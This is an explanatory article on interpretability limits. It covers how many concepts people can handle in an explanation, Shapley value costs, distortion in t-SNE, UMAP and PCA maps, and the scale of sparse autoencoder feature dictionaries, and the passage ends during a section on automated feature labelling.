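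Afterwards, participants saw a chart showing that explanations with more concepts have higher correctness, meaning they more often give the same class as the network. When asked how many concepts they preferred, 28% chose 8, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and 6% chose 64. The remaining 12% presumably chose 4, the only other option.

Ramaswamy and colleagues derive an upper bound of 32 concepts from these results, mainly because about 94% of participants wanted 32 or fewer. By the same reasoning, the bound could be 16, which satisfied 73%. The recognition task does not specifically support 32 either, because performance was already falling between 8 and 16 concepts and nobody attempted the task with 64. The study therefore provides good evidence that longer lists take more time and attention, but it does not show that the limit is 32.

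Later work has treated 32 concepts as a firmer limit. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites 32 as a "strict upper bound" and adds that people were most accurate with eight. Average accuracy was highest with eight, but the margin was far too small to recommend eight over 16 or 32.

### Setting the bound against earlier methods

Ramaswamy and colleagues contrast their bound with the number of concepts in earlier methods:

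| Method | Concepts used | Multiple of 32 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concept Bottleneck | 112 | 3.5 |
| IBD | 660 | 21 |
| NetDissect and Net2Vec | 1,197 | 37 |

Checking 112 concepts against a photograph at 1.4 seconds each would take more than two and a half minutes, and checking 1,197 would take almost half an hour.

However, these figures count the concepts a method can draw on, which may be far more than it shows a reader at once. NetDissect labels individual neurons from a vocabulary of 1,197 concepts, but a person reading the label "pool table" does not have to consider the other 1,196. IBD writes a prediction as a sum over concepts, and a tool can leave out all but the largest terms. The comparison is fairest for a concept bottleneck model, which predicts all its concepts and then calculates the class from them, so a full account of one prediction involves 112 numbers.

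### Experts, groups and shorter lists

The participants knew little about machine learning, rating their experience at 2.5 out of 5 on average. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect experts to recognise concepts about as well, since spotting a wall takes no technical knowledge, but they think developers might accept longer explanations if these are more correct. Both expectations are plausible but untested. Knowledge of the subject could matter more than knowledge of machine learning, since a birdwatcher can probably check thirty markings on a bird faster than a novice can.

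*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports separate studies of experts and lay people, who could correct the concepts that a model had predicted. In both studies, participants generally made fewer corrections as they gained experience, except that lay participants kept making about two corrections per sample when the sample had wrongly predicted concepts. People apparently learned to concentrate on the concepts that needed attention. This suggests that a long list may be tolerable if few entries need action, but it does not show how long the list can be.

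Grouping concepts might also raise the limit, but Ramaswamy and colleagues showed flat lists, and Huang and colleagues did not compare their clusters with an ungrouped version. Grouping makes a concept easier to find, but the reader must still judge each concept unless the group replaces its members, in which case their weights can cancel out. In an explanation for "bedroom" with 37 concepts, "bed" has a weight of +4.2, while coffee table, sofa, chair and armchair have weights of −1.5, −1.3, −0.8 and −0.6. If these five concepts were combined as "furniture", their weights would add up to zero for a photograph containing all of them, which would hide the best evidence for a bedroom.

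Another remedy is to keep a large vocabulary but activate only a few concepts for each image. *Clarity* (Panousis and Marcos, 2026) tests this on photographs of birds with 312 possible attributes, such as wing colour. People had marked each bird's attributes, so the paper could also measure precision, the share of active concepts that are present in the photograph.

A short list of concepts can still be wrong. One of the models kept about 11 concepts per photograph and identified 77.5% of the birds, but its precision was 54%, so nearly half of the concepts a reader saw were false. Another kept about 51 concepts per photograph and identified 83.2% of the birds, with a precision of only 15%. Its concepts evidently carried information that helped it name the bird, even though most of them did not describe the bird in the photograph.

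Fifty people then looked at images with their active concepts and judged whether the model had classified each image correctly. Panousis and Marcos averaged these judgements for each model to measure trust. The proportion of inactive concepts predicted trust poorly, while precision had a correlation of 0.94 with trust, and a combined score of sparsity, precision and accuracy had a correlation of 0.97. These correlations are based on averages for whole models, and such correlations tend to be higher than those between individual answers. Trust also differs from understanding, because a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer would raise trust.

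Showing 11 concepts at a time keeps each screen well under 32, but a reader who goes through many photographs will still see a large part of the 312-concept vocabulary. This approach is therefore better suited to checking one decision than to learning how the model works overall.

Other recent human studies mostly examine whether single concepts make sense:

- *ConEx* (2026) kept the ten most influential concepts per class. In its user studies, which had 58 participants, people saw an image with one concept highlighted and chose the best match from five candidates.
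- *FaCT* (2025) collected 38 complete responses to a survey that presented concepts one by one, each with its ten top images.
- *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) had 42 people rate concepts found in text and pick out the one excerpt in four that did not belong. Another 24 people took part in a test of whether explanations help readers to predict a model's output.

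A reader may find each concept clear but be unable to combine forty of them, so results on single concepts cannot confirm or refute a limit on how many concepts a person can use.

### Two input features or eight

When a model's inputs are columns in a table, they usually have names, so the reader does not have to recognise them in a picture. The number of features can still be a burden. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues studied this in four experiments with 3,800 participants, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to present a chance finding as a prediction.

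Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results. In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, the model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants either saw its coefficients or saw only its predictions. Another group had no model. Everyone who had a model saw the same apartments and rounded predictions, so differences in their behaviour came from how the model was presented.

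Participants guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model guessed its predictions most accurately. But they followed it no more closely than people followed the eight-feature model with hidden coefficients, even though following the model more closely would have improved their estimates.

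The last two apartments tested whether participants would notice a mistake. Both models added $350,000 for each bathroom, and one of these apartments had three bathrooms but only one bedroom, so its predicted price was much too high. Participants who could see the coefficients corrected this prediction less than those who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American median, gave the same result.

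Showing the coefficients caused this harm, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues do not attribute it to the number of features. The number of features mattered more for ordinary apartments, where people who saw all eight coefficients were the worst at guessing the model's predictions. Their own estimates were also the furthest from those predictions and had the largest errors. This comparison was not among the registered hypotheses, but the result held in both experiments.

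The coefficients may have distracted people from the odd number of bathrooms. The later experiments support this explanation. In the third, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw coefficients corrected mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, the disadvantage of seeing coefficients almost vanished among participants who saw a note that an apartment was unusual. Designers may therefore help users more by flagging unusual inputs than by removing a few features.

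These experiments show that far fewer than 32 input features can be too many. They do not establish a general limit, because they compared only two model sizes and every participant could see all eight values of each apartment, whichever model they had. Using eight coefficients is also harder than ticking eight concepts, because the reader has to multiply and add instead of leaving the sums to a computer.

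### Why exact Shapley values need 2^d subsets

Few models are simple enough to explain with a list of coefficients. In a more complicated model, the effect of an extra bathroom on a house's predicted price may depend on the floor area, so a tool needs another way to give each feature a single number. Many tools use Shapley values, which game theorists first used to divide a team's winnings among its members.

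Suppose a model predicts an apartment's price from its bathrooms and floor area, with a typical value replacing any feature left out. It predicts $500,000 with neither feature, $700,000 with only the bathrooms, $600,000 with only the floor area and $1,000,000 with both. The bathrooms raise the prediction by $200,000 if added first and by $400,000 if added after floor area, so their Shapley value is the average, $300,000. The same method gives floor area $200,000. Together the two values account for the $500,000 difference between the predictions with both features and with neither.

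With d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Each feature can be in a set or out of it, so there are 2^d sets. All of them have a weight above zero, and a complicated model may behave differently on any one of them, so an exact calculation cannot skip any. At 1,000 evaluations of the model per second, the cost rises like this:

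| Features | Sets to evaluate | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 256 | 0.3 seconds |
| 20 | about 1 million | 17 minutes |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 12 days |
| 40 | about 1 trillion | 35 years |

Tiny VGG has 12,288 inputs, so the number of possible sets of inputs has 3,700 digits. For some models, a tool doesn't have to evaluate every set. In a linear model, for example, a feature adds the same amount regardless of which other features are included, so one calculation per feature is enough. For other models, a tool can evaluate a sample of the sets, which gives an estimate with random error.

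It can also group the inputs first. In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, Li and Zhang (2023) studied networks that classify three-dimensional shapes made of 2,500 points. They treated each shape as 8 to 10 parts, such as the seat and front wheel of a motorbike, which leaves at most 1,024 sets of parts. The explanation then cannot distinguish between points in the same part.

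### What a top-20 chart hides

A tool may compute a value for every feature but draw bars for only the 20 largest, because a person cannot read them all. The many small values left out can add up to more than all the values shown.

A final bar for "all other features" is less reliable than the extra row in a top-k list, because positive and negative Shapley values can cancel out. If half of the features in that bar together push a prediction up by $200,000 and the rest push it down by $200,000, the bar has no length.

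Features that carry the same information divide its importance between them, so a chart that shows only the most important features can omit them all. If a table records income in five columns that the model uses interchangeably, income's total share of 10% becomes 2% for each column. A chart with a 3% cut-off would show none of them, and a reader would conclude that income hardly matters.

Bars for single features also conceal combinations. Li and Zhang give the example of "green hand", which means a beginner, although neither word does alone. A Shapley chart divides the phrase's effect between its two words, so the reader cannot tell that it depends on both together. Li and Zhang measured the effect of every combination of input features and found that, for a typical input, about 20 to 80 had a noticeable effect, meaning at least 5% of the strongest one. This is far fewer than the number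 of possible combinations, but a list of them would often exceed 20 entries.

### Short explanations and complete ones

A ranking shows which concepts matter most but not whether the ones at the top are enough. Yeh and colleagues proposed a completeness score to measure that. They keep only the concept scores of each input, train a small network to turn them back into activations, and pass these through the rest of the original model. The score compares the accuracy that survives with the accuracy of the full model:

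completeness = (accuracy from concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the model − accuracy of guessing)

A completeness score of 1 means the concepts preserve all of the model's accuracy, and 0 means they do no better than guessing. For a network that labels film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy, four concepts, two of negative phrases and two of positive ones, had a completeness of 0.97. Guessing is right half the time, so the four concepts alone must give an accuracy of about 89%.

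For this model, a complete explanation can be very short. Yeh and colleagues also describe an artificial model at the opposite extreme. It outputs "yes" if an odd number of its concepts are present and "no" otherwise, and each concept is present half the time, independently of the others. If even one concept is left out, the rest don't help predict the output, so completeness falls from 1 to 0. If there are 100 concepts, each has a Shapley value of 0.01, because they all contribute equally to the completeness score. A top-20 chart would show 20 bars adding up to 0.20, but a reader who knew only those 20 concepts could do no better than guess the output.

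Real models presumably fall between these cases, and the completeness score helps to place them. However, the score compares the predictions of the model and its concept-based version with the true labels, not with each other. The two could each be right on 90% of inputs and still disagree on up to 20%. A completeness of 1 therefore does not guarantee that the concepts explain the model's mistakes. It also does not guarantee that people can understand the concepts, as Yeh and colleagues acknowledge.

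An explanation can be incomplete because of its probe set, however many concepts it includes. Ramaswamy and colleagues retrained the last layer of their scene classifier on each of two probe sets to imitate the original predictions. The retrained layer had access to all the visual information in the preceding layer, which is more than any list of labelled concepts would provide. Its predictions matched the original ones on only 63.7% of images from one probe set and 75.7% from the other. The researchers regard these figures as upper bounds on how much of the model an explanation from each probe set can capture.

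Adding concepts may not make an explanation more faithful to the model. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) tested several concept discovery methods with increasing numbers of concepts. Four of them, including CRAFT and ICE, improved only marginally or got worse on at least one measure of faithfulness. For these methods, a longer list takes more effort to read and adds little. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily, and both levelled off, so a designer has a reason to stop adding concepts at that point. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD with few concepts but less faithful with many, so a test with a single number of concepts could favour either one.

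## Hidden dimensions and the two-dimensional map

A concept explanation can use only concepts that somebody has labelled or an algorithm has extracted. A map of activations doesn't need a list of concepts. It places similar inputs near each other, and the user looks for groups and works out what their members have in common. But the map has only two dimensions, while the layer it represents may have thousands.

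A tool records the layer's activations by attaching a forward hook, a small function that copies the layer's output whenever the model processes an input. Athreya and Rosen explain in *HOLE* (2025) that this requires no change to the model's architecture or source code. Each output becomes one point, so 5,000 photographs run through Tiny VGG give 5,000 points in the 1,690 dimensions of its last pooling layer. The tool finds the distance between two points by squaring the difference in each coordinate, adding the squares and taking the square root.

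### How PCA, t-SNE and UMAP place the points

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the points spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining spread. A point's positions along these two directions become its coordinates on the map. No other linear projection onto a plane keeps more of the variance, and a tool can show the share that PCA keeps.

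A two-dimensional map may capture only a small share of the variance in its data. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025), de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues used a language model to turn 485,900 paragraphs of the Simple English Wikipedia into vectors with 768 dimensions. The first two components held 6.6% of the variance. On a map of those two components, paragraphs that differ only in the other 766 directions land on the same spot.

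t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) tries to keep neighbours together instead of preserving variance. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out its steps:

1. For each point i, convert its distances to all other points into probabilities, with the highest for the nearest points:

   p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

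The sum covers every point k except i.
2. Choose σᵢ so that the probabilities spread over roughly a fixed number of neighbours, called the perplexity, which the user sets.
3. Average p(j|i) and p(i|j) and divide by the number of points to get one value pᵢⱼ per pair.
4. Place a dot on the map for each point. Give each pair of dots a value qᵢⱼ proportional to 1 / (1 + squared distance on the map), scaled so that all values add up to 1.
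5. Move the dots gradually to reduce the sum of pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ) over all pairs.

The sum in step 5 becomes large when neighbours lie far apart on the map. A pair of distant points has a tiny pᵢⱼ and adds almost nothing to the sum, so the method puts little weight on reproducing large distances.

UMAP starts from a graph that links each point to its k nearest neighbours. It then pulls linked dots together and pushes dots apart, whether or not they are linked, until the map settles. De Bodt and colleagues describe t-SNE in the same terms, but with a weaker pull, which is why UMAP's clusters look tighter. Both methods can produce different maps if the dots start in different places.

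### A limit on every flat map

At most three points on a plane can all be equally far apart. In general, n points need at least n − 1 dimensions to be equally far from each other. A layer with at least 999 dimensions can therefore hold 1,000 class centres (the average activation vector of each class) at equal distances from each other.

Suppose a method places n such points on a plane, with the map scaled so that the closest two images are 1 apart and the furthest two are D apart.

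- Draw a disc of radius 1/2 around each image. The centres are at least 1 apart, so the discs do not overlap, and their total area is nπ/4.
- Any two points inside the discs are at most D + 1 apart: D between the centres, plus 1/2 at each end.
- Of all flat shapes whose points are at most D + 1 apart, a disc of diameter D + 1 has the largest area, π(D + 1)²/4. Mathematicians call this the isodiametric inequality.

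The discs must fit within that area, so

nπ/4 ≤ π(D + 1)²/4, and therefore D ≥ √n − 1

For 1,000 points, D is at least 30.6, so one pair of classes looks more than 30 times as far apart as another even though the true distances are equal. The proof assumes nothing about how the method works, so it applies to PCA, t-SNE, UMAP and any method that replaces them. If a method puts two points on the same spot, the ratio is infinite and the bound still holds.

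The same argument with balls instead of discs gives a bound of ∛n − 1 for a three-dimensional view, or 9 for 1,000 points. Keeping the ratio down to 2 for 1,000 points would take at least seven dimensions, and the number needed grows with the logarithm of n. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations* (2025) proves that, for a typical pattern of neighbours among n points, keeping neighbours close and all other pairs apart also takes on the order of log n dimensions, even if the map measures distance in some unusual way.

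Exactly equal distances are an extreme case, but distances in wide layers can be nearly equal. If every coordinate is an independent random number from a bell curve, the distances between points typically vary by about 52% of their average in two dimensions and by only 2.6% in 768. Trained layers have more structure. The ImageNet networks that Alsallakh and colleagues studied separate broad groups of classes, so the centres of two dog breeds are probably closer than those of a dog and a lorry. The bound still applies within a group, so 100 equally distant breeds would have a ratio of at least 9 on the map.

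The distance between two clusters on the map therefore does not show how different they are, and even the order of the distances is unreliable. In the layer, each of the 1,000 centres has 999 equally near neighbours, but on the map at most six dots can lie at the minimum distance from any one dot. The algorithm and the starting positions determine which dots end up there. According to the reading instructions for *Ptolemy* (2026), a tool that draws UMAP maps of data analyses, dots far apart are unrelated, though dots twice as far apart are not twice as unrelated. If class centres are equally distant, a reader who inferred from this rule that nearby dots are more closely related would be wrong.

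### The same map from different data

t-SNE adds a problem of its own, which follows from step 1. If every squared distance grows by the same constant C, the top and bottom of the fraction both shrink by the factor exp(−C/2σᵢ²), which cancels out. The probabilities stay the same, and so does the map.

Suppose two groups of points have distances of 1 within each group and 3 between them. Adding 99 to each squared distance raises the squares from 1 and 9 to 100 and 108, so the distances become 10 and about 10.4. Points in different groups were three times as far apart as points in the same group, and now they are only 4% further apart. t-SNE draws the same gap between the groups before and after the change.

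Bergam and colleagues prove that any t-SNE map can also be produced from weakly clustered data, so the width of a gap in the map cannot show how well separated the groups are. They also constructed a weakly clustered counterpart to a real dataset of 2,638 cells, and the t-SNE maps of the two were hard to tell apart. The UMAP maps also looked similar, although the positions of the clusters changed.

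When all distances between points are nearly equal, tiny changes to them can rearrange the whole map. Bergam and colleagues took 200 equally distant points, changed the squared distances by 1% or less, and got strikingly different maps from both t-SNE and UMAP. They chose the changes to have this effect, so ordinary noise may alter the map less.

This property also helps in wide layers, because dimensions that contain only noise add roughly the same amount to every squared distance, and t-SNE ignores that amount. When Bergam and colleagues drew two real clusters in 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 dimensions, the true distances became more alike as the number of dimensions grew, but the map continued to show two clusters. A t-SNE map can therefore reveal that groups exist even at widths where it doesn't show how distinct they are.

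Outliers fare worse because step 2 gives every point neighbours, however distant, and those neighbours pull it towards the other points. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the frauds separate from the other records, but t-SNE mixed them in. Bergam and colleagues conclude that t-SNE is the wrong tool for finding outliers. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, based on a study by Xia and colleagues in which readers identified outliers best with t-SNE and UMAP. The most likely explanation is that the datasets contained different kinds of outlier. An analyst looking for rare failures of a model should not rely on either map alone.

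### Distortion, overplotting and settings

Overplotting, where dots cover each other, is a separate problem. It depends on the number of dots, their size and the size of the canvas. If each of the 485,900 Wikipedia paragraphs gets a dot of 3 × 3 pixels, their combined area is 1.7 times that of a 1600 × 1600 pixel canvas. A thousand class centres would leave that canvas nearly empty, but the distances between them could still be wrong by a factor of 30. Zooming in separates overlapping dots but does not change the ratio between any two distances.

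The usual remedy for overplotting is to make the dots more transparent, according to *De-cluttering Scatterplots with Integral Images* (2024). De Bodt and colleagues also recommend smaller dots and a random drawing order, because a small group can otherwise disappear under a large one.

Some patterns in a two-dimensional map come from the method and its settings. Ros, Arleo and Paulovich (2026), in *Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots*, scattered 2,000 points at random on a flat sheet in three-dimensional space. PCA recovered an exact flat map of these points, but t-SNE, with a perplexity of 30, drew gaps and clumps that were not in the data. Neither the √n − 1 bound nor overplotting can explain those gaps.

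Rerunning t-SNE with different perplexities and starting positions can partly test whether a gap in the map is real. A gap that appears in only some runs is probably an artefact, but one that appears in every run may still be far too wide. Users may also not know which settings to vary. Jeon and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners, five of whom had difficulty choosing a final map because the result changed so much with the settings. Three of those five did not know how to set them properly.

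### What readers and quality scores detect

Readers can see that a plot is crowded, and experiments show how much a better design helps them. *PixelatedScatter* (2025) tested ways of drawing large scatterplots with several classes. When plots were drawn with the paper's own method, participants judged which regions were denser with almost 90% accuracy at every canvas size. With every method, outliers became harder to find as the canvas grew, because each region contained more coloured pixels. A larger screen therefore does not fix every effect of overplotting. Very small plots also cause problems, as people in *Offsetting Perceptual Bias in Visual Clustering* (2024) saw fewer clusters in scatterplots 50 pixels wide than in plots 350 pixels wide.

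Distortion is harder to notice because the dots do not show the original distances. Jeon and colleagues report that a study by Xia and colleagues found that readers identified clusters best with t-SNE and UMAP but compared the distances between clusters more accurately with methods such as PCA. Yet *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that analysts commonly interpret distances between clusters on maps that do not preserve them, and that they widely use PCA to look for clusters.

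The advice to use PCA to judge distances holds only if two components capture most of the variance. For 1,000 equally distant centres, every direction has the same variance, so two components keep 2/999 of it, or 0.2%. PCA would then be no more useful than t-SNE for this.

*Understanding Bias in Perceiving Dimensionality Reduction Projections* (Doh, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people favoured visually striking maps over faithful ones. The bias was stronger when colours marked the classes and when people had less time to look. Since t-SNE and UMAP produce clearly separated clusters, an analyst choosing among several maps by eye may pick the one that most exaggerates the separation.

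A tool can compute quality scores that compare the map with the original data. Stress measures how much the distances between pairs of points changed. Trustworthiness measures the extent to which neighbours on the map are also neighbours in the data. Ros and colleagues report that both scores barely distinguished the exact PCA map of the flat sheet from the t-SNE map with false gaps. The scores average over pairs or points, so a false gap can have little effect on them when most points keep their neighbours.

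In *Necessary but not Sufficient* (2025), Machado, Behrisch and Telea went further and created misleading maps that still scored well. Telea (2025), in *What is a good projection*, gives the scores of one t-SNE map before and after such tampering:

| Score (higher is better) | Original map | Spoiled map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trustworthiness | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Continuity | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Neighbourhood hit | 0.94 | 0.87 |
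| Jaccard | 0.37 | 0.13 |

An analyst who saw only a trustworthiness of 0.98 would have no reason to doubt the spoiled map. The Jaccard score, which compares each point's neighbours on the map with its neighbours in the data, was low enough to clearly warn them. It was also low for the original map, so a high trustworthiness score offers little reassurance even when nobody has tampered with the map.

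Ros and colleagues propose a score for the empty areas themselves, the Gap Index. It divides the map into triangles with dots at their corners and compares each with the triangle that the same three points form in the original space. If a triangle takes up a share A of the total area on the map and a share B in the original space, its deformation is

(A − B) / max(A, B)

A triangle with 2% of the area on the map and 0.5% in the data scores 0.75, which means the map has stretched it. The tool can colour stretched triangles red and compressed ones blue, so a reader sees which gaps to distrust. The calculation is fast, with time growing as N log N for N points.

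The Gap Index does not detect distortion in the distances used in the proof. If 919 equally distant points are placed on a regular triangular grid in the shape of a hexagon, all the grid's triangles are equal both on the map and in the original space, so the score shows no deformation. Yet the furthest dots are 34 times as far apart as the closest ones. The index can therefore be used to check a gap between adjacent clusters, but not to justify comparing distances across the whole map.

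### Displays that keep the original dimensions

Parallel coordinates avoid projection by giving each dimension its own vertical axis. Each input becomes a line that crosses every axis at the height of its activation in that dimension. This works for ten dimensions. With 768, a screen 1,920 pixels wide has 2.5 pixels per axis. The lines also directly compare only neighbouring axes, or 767 of the 294,528 possible pairs.

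Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues introduced LSTMVis in 2016 to explain LSTMs, networks that read text one word at a time and update a vector of hidden states after each word. The tool drew each dimension of this vector as a line running along the text, and it searched the hundreds of lines for patterns so that the user did not have to. When the user selected a phrase, the tool listed the dimensions that stayed above a threshold throughout it, then looked for other passages in which the same dimensions were high together. If the matches were all noun phrases, for instance, the user had a hypothesis about what those dimensions tracked.

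A search like this can handle a wide layer, but wider layers produce more chance matches. If each dimension is above the threshold half the time, independently for each word, it will stay above the threshold throughout a three-word phrase one time in eight. A layer of 1,000 dimensions would then produce about 125 chance matches, and a layer of 10,000 would produce about 1,250. The user can reduce this number by selecting a longer phrase or raising the threshold.

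A heatmap of distances has one row and one column per input, and each square's colour shows the distance between two inputs in the original space. Its size depends on the number of inputs, not on the layer's width. It would show 1,000 equally distant centres correctly, as one colour everywhere off the diagonal. It also showed a difference between the Bergam team's two cell datasets that t-SNE had hidden. But 2,638 cells need almost 7 million squares, more than three times the number of pixels on a 1920 × 1080 screen, so larger datasets require sampling or averaging.

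Topological summaries describe how points connect instead of where they lie. Persistent homology, in its simplest form, starts with every point on its own and links any two points at most ε apart. As ε grows, groups merge, and each group's bar ends at the ε where it joined another. Two well-separated clusters leave one bar much longer than the rest. Equally distant points all merge at once, so their bars correctly end at the same value. However, a thin trail of points between two clusters can join them early, and in wide layers many bars may have similar lengths. HOLE, a tool by Athreya and Rosen, uses such summaries to compare layers, while the older TopoAct draws a graph of the branches and loops in one layer.

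The displays remain useful for different questions as the layer gets wider:

| Display | Question it can still answer |
| --- | --- |
| PCA | What are the two main directions of variation, and how much do they leave out? |
| t-SNE or UMAP | Which inputs might form a group? |
| Parallel coordinates | How do a few chosen dimensions vary together? |
| Pattern matching | Where else are these dimensions active together? |
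| Heatmap of distances | How far apart are these groups? |
| Persistent homology | At what distance do groups merge? |

### Checking a pattern in the original space

Supporters of projections argue that maps are meant to suggest ideas. De Bodt and colleagues compare them to a microscope and cite examples from their own work, including clusters of retracted papers in a collection of abstracts. Maps have also revealed wrong labels and duplicated samples. The Wikipedia example supports this use of maps, which critics have likened to reading tea leaves. UMAP and t-SNE showed clusters that matched topics such as video games and mathematics, while PCA and a method designed to preserve distances produced fuzzy clouds because the distances were nearly all alike.

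This defence works only if somebody checks the ideas afterwards. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) warns users not to trust UMAP's patterns without validating them by experiment. De Bodt and colleagues advise against running further analysis on the two map coordinates, which would carry the map's distortions into the result.

Suppose a developer sees the koala photographs split into two groups on a t-SNE map of Tiny VGG's last pooling layer. A check could go like this:

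1. Look at the photographs and find a rule that defines the groups without the map, such as koalas in trees and koalas held by people.
2. Collect new koala photographs, sort them by the rule and run them through the model. The developer chose the groups because they looked separate, so the old photographs would favour the hypothesis.
3. Using all 1,690 dimensions, compute each photograph's average distance a to its own group and b to the other group. The silhouette score, (b − a) / max(a, b), is near 1 for strong separation and near 0 for none.
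4. Shuffle the group labels many times and recompute the average score. If the real score is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

A split can be weak but still statistically significant. With a = 10 and b = 10.4, the score is only 0.04, but with enough photographs the shuffling test could still rule out chance. The size of the gap on the map would not change either result.

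Some developers would instead train a linear classifier to tell the groups apart. In a wide layer, only its accuracy on new photographs counts as evidence, because a linear classifier may separate the training photographs perfectly even if they were grouped at random. In d dimensions, this is always possible with up to d + 1 points, unless the points line up in some special way. Tiny VGG's layer has 1,690 dimensions, so the limit is 1,691 photographs.

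To check which classes are similar, the developer can compute the distances between class centres directly instead of using the map. A thousand classes give 499,500 distances, which a computer can rank in under a second. Confirming a difference shows only that the layer encodes it, not that the model's answers depend on it. To test that, the developer has to change the activations and see whether the answers change.

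## Millions of learned features in language models

The hidden dimensions of a language model have no names, and it is often impossible to find good ones. For *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) inspected 50 random neurons in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet model. The neurons were typically polysemantic, meaning that they responded in several unrelated contexts, so no short label would fit them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces such neurons with learned features that are easier to label, but there can be millions of features.

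### Why one neuron has several meanings

The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis. A layer with n dimensions has at most n directions at right angles to each other, but a wide layer has far more directions that are almost at right angles. According to the hypothesis, a model uses these extra directions to represent more things than it has dimensions, so each neuron helps represent many of them.

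Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents rain as (1, 0), tax as (0, 1) and chess as (0.71, 0.71). The first neuron responds to rain and chess, and the second to tax and chess. Neither neuron has a single meaning, although each direction does. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, so their directions can overlap much less than these do.

An SAE looks for the directions. Its encoder computes an activation for each learned feature i from the layer's activation vector x:

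aᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Its decoder then computes x̂, the weighted sum of directions dᵢ that approximates x. Training adjusts both parts to reduce

‖x − x̂‖² + λ (a₁‖d₁‖ + … + aₘ‖dₘ‖)

The first term penalises a poor approximation and the second penalises activity. In the example, a dictionary with all three directions can reproduce the chess vector exactly, either as 0.71 × rain + 0.71 × tax or as 1 × chess. The total activity is 1.42 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the penalty favours the single chess feature. That feature is easier to read than either neuron, but the user has three items to read instead of two.

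Templeton and colleagues also inspected 50 random features and found them much easier to interpret than the neurons. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token, even with a dictionary of 34 million.

### Dictionary sizes and reading time

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Most later releases have smaller dictionaries but cover every layer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) and *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) describe several of these releases from 2024 and 2025, and *Qwen-Scope* (2026) introduces dictionaries for seven Qwen models.

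| Model | Year | Features per dictionary | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2024 | 1,048,576; 4,194,304; 33,554,432 | Templeton and colleagues |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2024 | 16,384 | *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 32,768; 131,072 | *Beyond a Bag of Features* |
| Gemma 3, five sizes | 2025 | 16,384; 262,144 | *Beyond a Bag of Features* |
| Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | 2026 | 32,768 to 131,072 | *Qwen-Scope* |

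Small dictionaries add up across layers. With 16,384 features in each of its 26 layers, Gemma-2-2B has 425,984 features, compared with 239,616 neurons in its feed-forward blocks. One of the Qwen models has 48 layers with 131,072 features each, or about 6.3 million in total.

At ten seconds per feature, reading every feature in the largest Claude dictionary would take about 93,000 hours, or 47 working years of 2,000 hours. Much of that time would be spent on dead features, which never activated in a sample of ten million tokens. They made up 2% of the smallest dictionary, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest. Skipping them would leave about 11.7 million features, which would take 16 working years to read.

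More recent work reports far fewer dead features, but in smaller dictionaries. *ScopeSAE* (2026) kept more than 97% of features in use on four models, with 32,768 features for the largest. That share is no better than in the smallest Claude dictionary, so it does not show that a dictionary of 34 million features could avoid the problem.

A dictionary of 16,384 features is more manageable, taking about 46 hours to read at ten seconds per feature, although all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B would take seven months. If 300 features are active on a single token, reading only those still takes 50 minutes, and 300 is more than nine times the proposed limit of 32 concepts for an explanation.

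### Labels written by language models

Researchers therefore have language models do most of the reading. A typical procedure has four steps:

1. Run a large collection of text through the model and the SAE, and record where each feature is active.
2. Give a second language model some of the passages that activate a feature, with the activation of each token.
3. Ask it for a short description of what the passages have in common. This becomes the label.
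4. Test whether the label helps to predict which other passages activate the feature.

Neuronpedia, a public website, provides labels made in this way along with example passages. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, used its data to build a tool for finding bad labels. They scored each label in three ways:

- **Detection.** A language model reads the label and some passages, and decides which passages activate the feature.
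- **Fuzzing.** The language model sees passages with certain tokens marked, and decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature.
- **Embedding.** A program turns the label and the passages into vectors and checks whether the activating passages are closer to the label than the others are.

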